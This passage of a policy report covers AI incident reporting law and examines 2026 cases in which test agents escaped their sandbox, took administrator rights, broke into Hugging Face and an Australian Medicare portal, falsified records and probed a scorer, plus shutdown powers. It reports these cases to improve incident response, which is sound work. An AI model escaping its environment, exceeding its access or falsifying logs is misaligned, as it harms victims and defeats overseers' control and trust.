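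The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, applies from 2 August 2026 (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). But the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems themselves to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to report on. It would be safer to prepare the reporting process now, because the amendment did not change Article 73's start date.

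The amendment offers no such delay for general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a company that built both the model and the system that runs on it reports to the AI Office rather than to a national authority.

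The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) dates from 2022, but the rule that would put it into effect is still not in force. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). For now, federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents under other requirements, while CISA only encourages most companies to do so. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). It would generally exempt small businesses, and a company that had already reported an incident to another federal agency could avoid reporting it again if that agency had a sharing agreement with CISA. CISA has estimated that the rule could cover about 316,000 organisations, according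 to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that the defence and securities duties already apply and will continue alongside CIRCIA. The Vanguard USA reports that Congress is also considering a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

Most of these laws apply only when there is serious harm or an unlawful intrusion, which leaves gaps. PocketOS's customers would have needed to know that its agent had deleted the database. But the agent had permission to delete it, so a lawyer could reasonably doubt that the deletion happened "without lawful authority", as the proposed CIRCIA trigger requires. The deletion also caused no deaths or catastrophe of the kind that the state frontier laws address.

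China's cyber rules cover more kinds of incident and set much shorter deadlines. Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* explains that the definition of an incident includes software defects and malfunctions as well as attacks. An AI malfunction that damages data could therefore qualify without any argument about lawful authority. Operators of critical infrastructure must report significant incidents within one hour, state bodies within two and other network operators within four.

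### One breach from hour 0

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer's agent is doing routine work on a Monday in spring 2027 when it finds an old password and, without being told to, uses it to enter a customer's database. The customer is a listed transport company with some passengers in the EU. In this scenario, CIRCIA has taken effect as proposed, the developer has signed the EU code, and its contract with the customer requires written notice within 24 hours of discovery.

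| Time | Event | Deadlines that start | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 9:00 | The agent enters the database | None | Nobody has noticed |
| Hour 6 | The developer's analyst confirms where the agent went | Contract notice: hour 30. EU code, if the breach is serious: hour 126 | Whether an attacker instructed the agent, and what it copied |
| Hour 8 | The developer telephones the customer | Possibly CIRCIA: hour 80 | Whether the agent read personal data |
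| Hour 12 | The customer's own logs show that it did | CIRCIA at the latest, and GDPR: hour 84 | How many people, and where any copies are |
| Hour 56, Wednesday 17:00 | The customer's executives judge the breach material to investors | SEC filing: the following Tuesday | The cost and the cause |
| Hour 120 | Investigators find that the agent deceived its developer to get around a monitor | If this meets the legal definition, New York: hour 192. California: day 20 | Why the agent did it |
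| Week 5 | Analysts finish the list of affected passengers | Notices to individuals, where the law requires them and if not already due | Possibly the cause |

None of the deadlines starts at the time of the breach, so an organization with better monitoring has to report sooner. The first call at hour 8 could be this short: "One of our AI agents entered your passenger database at 9:00 today through the account named in this message. We have stopped the agent. Please cancel the account and keep all access logs. We do not yet know what it copied, and will call again at 20:00."

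The customer has to decide whether that call gave it a "reasonable belief" under CIRCIA. According to Mondaq's account of the law, this requires less than a confirmed conclusion, but some facts must support it. The developer named an account and a time in the call, so a cautious customer would count from hour 8 and report by hour 80, even if the investigation is still under way.

The customer makes most of these reports because the breach happened on its systems. TechRadar advises victims to report the intrusion to CISA, law enforcement, their industry's information-sharing body and any platform whose interface the agent abused. The developer has fewer legal deadlines in the first two days, although it holds the transcripts that show what happened.

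At hour 84 the customer still cannot tell the authorities how many passengers the breach affects. Working out whose data an intruder saw can take weeks or months in a large incident, according to Mondaq's *Managing The Long Tail Of A Data Breach*. An up-to-date map of where personal data is stored shortens the work. Some US states set their own deadlines for notifying individuals, and the GDPR requires notifying them without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The customer may therefore need to warn passengers in general terms before it knows everyone affected.

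The finding at hour 120 shows why somebody must keep checking the legal triggers after the first reports go out. Before that finding, the breach looks like a cyber incident outside the state frontier laws. Evidence of deception could bring it under those laws, but only if it also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers and engineers will have to judge that together, and they should record the hour when they do.

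### From company to government and back

Most warnings still travel voluntarily. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025), which grew out of two exercises with industry, describes a route through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. It works roughly like this:

1. A company sends CISA a description of the incident or weakness, the AI system involved, how staff noticed it, the technical evidence and any steps taken so far.
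2. The company marks how far the information may travel, using the Traffic Light Protocol. The labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone.
3. CISA checks the report, compares it with others and may ask for more detail or offer help.
4. CISA turns what it has learned into warnings or advice, and shares these with partners, other agencies, possible victims or the public, within the limits the company set.
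5. Recipients search their own systems and send back what they find.

If the retailer reported its leak, CISA could pass on the wording and origin of the hidden instruction without naming the retailer. Another shop might then find the same email before its agent read it.

Companies hesitate to share such details if a regulator or a court could use them. The playbook relies partly on the legal protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lapsed in October 2025 and Congress then renewed it for short periods, so a company should check its status before relying on it.

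There is little evidence that the playbook is still in use. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Nelson said the working definition of an attack on AI was shared with the CISA playbook, so at least the definition was still current. But this does not show that companies are sending reports through the process. The government has also been developing other arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) reports that officials announced a forthcoming AI security collaboration framework in February, and that CISA has since set up an alliance called ANCHOR-CI to expand information-sharing on critical infrastructure. A company that wrote the 2025 contact details into its plan should test them.

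The playbook also covers only weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them. That includes the retailer's prompt injection but not an agent that acts on its own. For control incidents, the voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA under practice 9 are a better fit.

AI developers also share information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Those capabilities include model autonomy, so a developer could use the agreement to warn its rivals that a training method makes agents more likely to escape. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as preparing incident responses or improving monitors. The Forum says it designed the arrangement to protect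 trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

In the pilot, only the six member companies share information. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures or examples. It plans to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. For now, a retailer or the victim of an agent's intrusion receives these warnings only if a member passes them on outside the pilot.

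### Speed and breadth

The Forum objects that broad reporting rules could bury serious incidents under trivial ones. Vague triggers would also lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the results. Industry commenters made a similar complaint about CIRCIA, arguing that CISA's proposed definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

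The Forum warns about deadlines that assume a finished analysis, and its warning applies strongly to agents. At hour 6 in the example, nobody knows whether an attacker instructed the agent. If the form required an answer, the developer would have to guess, and investigators might then spend days looking for an attacker who does not exist.

Victims have a strong argument for early notice. Until someone tells them about the breach, they cannot cancel a stolen credential, look for what the agent left behind or stop their logs from expiring. Several of the delays in 2026 lasted months. The developer may be the only party that knows about the breach, so victims can stay exposed while it prepares a complete account.

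The Forum's arguments are much weaker against notifying victims than against reporting to government. A victim hears only about its own systems, so it would not receive thousands of low-impact reports from other companies, and it can cancel an account without knowing the root cause. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, calls for tying reporting duties to their public purpose, which here would mean different triggers for different audiences. The trigger for telling a victim should be evidence that an agent reached its system without permission, even if the harm is still unclear.

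An analyst should confirm the contact before anyone calls an outside company. In the triage example above, only one alert in 112 was real, so calling at every alert would produce 111 false warnings for each true one, and recipients would soon stop answering. Confirming the contact may take minutes if the network logs are good.

Reporting to government in stages resolves most of the dispute over speed. The first report gives the known effects, the time of discovery and a contact, and marks the cause as unknown. Later reports add or correct facts. CIRCIA would require supplemental reports, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows an incomplete initial report. Signatories to the EU's code of practice update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Forum could accept staged reporting without giving up its main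 point, since it objects to deadlines that assume the cause is known. Staged reporting adds work during the response, so authorities should keep the first form short and not penalise honest corrections.

Reporting in stages does not settle how broad the trigger should be. The Forum wants reporting thresholds tied to concrete harms or other precise criteria. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 depends on harm, so an attacker could take control of an agent without triggering a report if no listed harm followed. The same weakness might exist in thousands of other agents. Voluntary sharing could warn others, but it leaves the decision to a company that may prefer to keep quiet.

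Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, remove identifying details and protect people who report honest mistakes. A sensible version for AI would require reports of serious harm and of confirmed, significant breaches of outside systems, while keeping reports of most near misses voluntary and protected. This would cover more than a rule based only on harm, but it would not require a report when a firewall blocks a single forbidden connection. It is uncertain whether authorities could handle the number of reports.

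### What a report on an agent should contain

In its updated reporting form, released on 9 November 2026, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats, according to MeriTalk. The form also sorts the adversary's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. These questions help CISA connect attacks by the same group. They are less suited to incidents in which an AI agent had no adversary behind it, because the list of techniques covers how the agent got in but not what task it was doing or how much freedom it had.

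Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should include. The table applies the main items to the retailer's leak.

| Item | What the retailer would report |
|---|---|
| Intended and actual autonomy | The agent should have asked before sending data in bulk, but sent it without approval |
| Available and used tools | It could search, read and send; it used all three, with these recipients and results |
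| Identity and delegation | Whose permissions it used, and which person or agent gave it the task |
| Memory and outside data | Which email it read, where that came from, and whether it saved the instruction for later |
| Other agents | Which agents took part and what messages they exchanged |

Most importantly, the report has to distinguish what the system did from what it was designed to do. It has to show that the retailer's agent sent the records and that the approval step never ran, because a list of permissions would show only that the agent could send email. The memory entry is also easy to miss. If the agent stored the hidden instruction, deleting the email will not prevent a second leak.

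The list is a proposal based on expert judgment, and nobody has yet shown that reports in this form lead to faster repairs. It would be unwise to send every item to an authority. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens, for example, because tokens help trace an action. A company should store the token securely and report only an identifier for it, since a working token in a leaked report would let someone else into the system.

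A company can keep more evidence than it discloses. An attacker might cause an incident to force a rival to reveal secrets in its report. Fixed categories reveal less than free text, but a rare combination of categories can still identify a company. The public version of a report may therefore need broader categories than the version for investigators.

Legal minimums for logging won't supply all of this evidence. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems and at least six months' retention, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. An attacker could also plant instructions in an agent's memory gradually over more than six months, by which time the earliest logs may have been deleted.

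Transcripts can also put the recipient at risk because they may contain the hidden instruction that caused the incident. If the receiving authority uses an AI agent to sort reports, the agent could follow that instruction too. The sender should clearly mark hostile text, and the recipient should open it with a tool that cannot send messages or change records. Participants in NIST's workshop asked for common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov, and MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine what AI incidents require. Until NIST publishes guidance, a company can add the five items in the table to its existing cyber form and leave unknown fields blank until the next update.

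## Two incidents of 2026 measured against the protocol

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so both were control incidents. OpenAI could not have followed the ten October practices, which did not exist yet, but enough dates are now public to show where each response was delayed.

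### From a note in May to a statement in July

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI was running the models without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure their full ability. The company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through a shared package server. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

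| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team sees the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call responders trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
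| 4–5 July | Agent traffic crashes the server, and responders find that agents have taken administrator rights | The leaders of incident response |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents get back onto the internet | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents are responsible | The public |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to an attack on its own systems | OpenAI's responders |
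| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same agents | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | The public |

The agents got in by exploiting unknown software flaws and using credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories.

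### How long each step took

| Interval | Length | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| First note to intrusion | 60 days | Good, although an agent had written a stray file to the server as early as 20 April |
| First sighting by staff to intrusion | About 46 days | Fair, because OpenAI dates the sighting only to around 26 May |
| First known alert to intrusion | 14 days | Good |
| Intrusion to containment | About 2 days | Poor |
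| Containment to attribution | About 7 days | Fair, because the date of containment is approximate |
| Attribution to notifying Hugging Face | Same day | Good |
| Attribution to public statement | 1 day | Good |

The time to containment is the hardest to establish. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That fits OpenAI's dates if Hugging Face noticed the agents on 11 July. But many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could not establish in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The attack may have slowed partly because OpenAI's tests were finishing. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its figure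 for how long the campaign lasted.

### Warnings that staff had already seen

OpenAI's biggest missed opportunity came on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion. The on-call responders had worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised against stopping the run, and OpenAI does not say why. They may have taken signs of an attack for the test working as intended, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. Under the illustrative severity scale above, an agent that has left its task is at least a level 3 incident and its owner pauses it, which in this case would have delayed a test.

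On 5 July the people in charge of the response, who had to decide whether to restart, did not know about the message board or understand its importance. One team had seen it in May, and the June responders had identified it too. If responders had been required to check a shared record of near misses before any restart, they could have learned what others in the company already knew.

The conventional part of the July response went well. Within about five and a half hours of opening a security incident, OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online. It told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. These steps closed the route the agents had used but did not change their tendency to look for another. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

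Another warning came on 6 July, the day before cyber tests resumed, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, according to OpenAI's timeline. A team that ran the replay described in practice 7 and treated these attempts as near misses would have had good reason not to resume the tests.

From 8 July, the clearest evidence was in the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that described attacking an outside company as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Other agents declined to take part. OpenAI already had monitors that read this kind of reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests.

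OpenAI's two August publications differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is fairer, because by 27 June responders could see without hindsight that agents had left their task.

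### Whether the new monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is believable because the agents described what they were doing so openly. A day would have left ample time to apply the company's new 30-minute rule for pausing serious cases.

The claim still deserves some caution. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident while investigating it, so checking them against the same incident may overstate how well they work. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the claim, and responders who receive a thousand alerts a day may not act on the right one.

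Paging the security team would not by itself have stopped the agents, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than better monitoring does because it makes pausing the default. However, the rule still needs a working stop mechanism.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face handled its side well. It detected the intrusion, cut off the agents and cancelled stolen credentials without help from the company whose agents were responsible. It reconstructed the attack with open models it ran itself, according to OpenAI's statement of 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by the time it publicly disclosed the intrusion.

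Hugging Face issued its first notice about three days after the attack ended. According to Dubach, the company reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials and was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. It added a detailed timeline in late July and then corrected parts of it, including who had run one of the outside systems that the agents used. Waiting for a final version would have delayed the warning by at least two weeks.

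### Seven days to find the source

Each company had evidence the other needed. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account the agents had used to store files.

The companies were in contact before either had identified the source of the attack. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name and the companies had compared technical evidence, they could have identified the source about three days sooner.

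OpenAI had particular reason to suspect its own agents when Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous AI agent, because 11 days earlier it had found its agents with administrator rights they should not have had. A developer in that position should search its outbound traffic the same day.

The discovery instead began when agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, which triggered the alert of 19 July. These attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two because its attacker had used them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network after 13 July, attribution might have taken much longer.

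OpenAI was slow to stop the agents even after the alert, which arrived at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The wider shutdown took days. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all workloads from the model's family by 23 July, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. An up-to-date inventory of running models should have shown that version sooner.

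Notification was the fastest step. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and told the public the next day. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline are counted from the start of the intrusion, so nearly all of that delay came before OpenAI made the connection.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

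In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had got their answers. A repair that only protected the answer key better would have left that motive in place.

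The agents also tried to disguise their own records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if they describe different records.

The terms of the investigation limit what it can establish. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the large volume of material, and they say these agents are often unreliable. They acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their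 judgment calls, but they stand by their findings.

Most importantly for incident response, the researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, so their report does not explain why staff let the June run continue. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not disclosed the exact instructions it gave the agents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations by people able to search training data for similar behaviour.

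### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Australian breach while searching its records for other incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent broke in. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Some early coverage, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts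 rebuke* (2026), dated the breach to 18 July, but the released documents support June.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | OpenAI or Services Australia, by noticing |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Both |
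| First reading to prime minister's office | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days | Services Australia |

The email went out 83 days after the breach, counting by Australian dates. The more common figure of 84 days starts from 18 June, the US date when the breach happened.

The 29-day delay is the clearest failure of notification. OpenAI had a record of the breach, while Services Australia did not know that its server had a flaw or that anyone had exploited it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

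The email contained much of what a first notice needs. It described what the model had done, which kinds of files it had read and what OpenAI had found no sign of, and it offered a briefing. But OpenAI presented it as a report of a "security vulnerability" and sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, so Services Australia handled it as that kind of report. Its staff found the message in a "daily sweep" a day and a half later and, after the weekend, began to check whether the flaw was real.

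Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that they confirmed the flaw on 15 September, the day Services Australia told the national cyber security centre. KBIA reports that the government was not confident it knew what the AI agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. A phone call to Services Australia's head of security could have saved much of that time. The agency also needed a rule that sends any message admitting to a break-in straight to its duty team.

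### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI first attributed the delay between discovering the breach and notifying those affected to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to them. He added that staff had looked for technical contacts because they saw the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

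The second explanation accounts for the choice of inbox. The first is a weak reason for waiting 29 days, because OpenAI could have reported the break-in long before it finished checking the details. The size of the search, which covered billions of runs, may explain more of the delay. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. But short early notices matter more when many organisations are waiting to be told, since each has an open weakness.

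OpenAI had given Hugging Face same-day notice of an intrusion only three weeks before it recorded the Medicare breach. Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion and had gone public, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel credentials. In Australia, nobody outside the company knew about the breach, and companies could decide whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. Two cases cannot prove that this difference caused the delay, but they do support a legal duty to notify victims.

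### What each case changed

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI safety incident plan. The company says that it will set:

- severity levels that decide when staff must escalate, including for agents that coordinate without permission;
- the teams that must join each response;
- who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart.

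These are the decisions that went wrong in June and July. OpenAI now also requires reasoning monitors on all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which addresses one likely cause, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

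The Medicare breach changed how OpenAI notifies others. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now contact affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. It is also reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

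The Australian government closed the portal and moved its data to a more secure system. It also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. HeadTopics reports that the plans include:

- mandatory reporting of AI breaches within a set time, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly;
- a regulator that can test models and impose penalties;
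- work on a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent a model from causing such harm.

The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not yet said how long companies will have to report. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government expects OpenAI to face no penalty for the June breach. Federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether existing law covers what the agent did.

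Both incidents began inside one company, with unreleased agents running under reduced safeguards. They are a poor guide to how often agents escape elsewhere, or to how a retailer would handle a faulty agent it had bought. Neither is known to have put anyone in physical danger, so they did not test whether staff would shut down a system that people depended on.

The two incidents also give little evidence on whether the repairs work. OpenAI changed its monitoring, network limits, training and response rules at about the same time, so even a long period without incidents would not show which change had helped. The 48-hour notice to New South Wales is encouraging, but Kwon credited it to an alarm that now sounds during tests. The notice therefore does not show how quickly OpenAI would report a breach it found months later in old logs.

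## Government response when one company cannot contain the failure

OpenAI could stop its agents in the two 2026 incidents because the models ran on computers it controlled. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is harder to contain. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates credentials that nobody has listed, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent feeds it false logs.

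The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines, the firm does not know there is anything to stop, and each hospital sees only its own intrusion. Someone with authority over all of them has to connect the reports, decide they amount to an emergency and order the data centre to act. If the victims and the machines are in different countries, no single government has that authority.

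### Powers that exist today

Officials would mostly have to adapt powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

| | Who could act | Existing power | Main limit in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Commerce Department; state governors | Export controls; state emergency laws | Lawmakers wrote neither for AI, and no standard sets out when to use them |
| UK | Ministers | Export Control Act 2002; temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Export controls barely affect use at home, and ministers would have to draft regulations during the crisis |
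| EU | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Article 93 of the AI Act | It belongs to product supervision and sets no emergency timetable |
| China | Central and local authorities | Emergency Response Law; National Emergency Response Plan | The detailed guidance for AI is not binding |

The US has already used export controls this way. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone.

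The government's evidence for the ban was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that the jailbreak would have let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models already in use could do the same. Outsiders had little basis for judging between the two accounts because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. The government lifted the ban after several weeks, but CEPA argues that it had already hurt defenders who used the models to protect their systems.

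Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that giving someone access to a model "releases" controlled technology to them. Even if the order was lawful, it only restricted who could use the models, and it led to a shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate the restricted users from the rest. A similar order would do little about an agent that an American firm was running on American machines.

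British law has the same weakness, because neither the Export Control Act nor the Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers control of a model that runs in the US. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls the legal grounds for ordering shutdowns "muddled and fragmented". It says the Export Control Act could cover AI, but that the Act's main purpose is to stop risky technology from leaving the country. The Civil Contingencies Act is broader, since it lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare.

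In the EU, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Taking a model off the market would not necessarily stop copies that are already running. The EU gets some advance warning because developers that sign its code of practice define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it.

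China has gone furthest in including AI in emergency planning. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a response guide for generative AI with ten types of incident and four severity levels. In early 2026 regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source agent, at government agencies and state-owned companies. A state can restrict its own offices more easily than it can find every private copy, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would handle an agent that had spread.

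### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed US proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order such a company to limit or shut down a system after any of the following:

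- unintended conduct by the system that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- interference with an instruction to shut down;
- concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users where practicable. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not hold a shutdown button itself. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

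The triggers fit the events of 2026 poorly. The bill excludes events during red-teaming or other structured testing, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that they left the test when they left its controlled environment, but nobody should have to settle that question during an intrusion. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because the model had neither caused the listed harm nor pursued a goal of its own. On the other hand, the concealment trigger requires no minimum level of harm, so it might cover a coding agent that hides one small change from a monitor.

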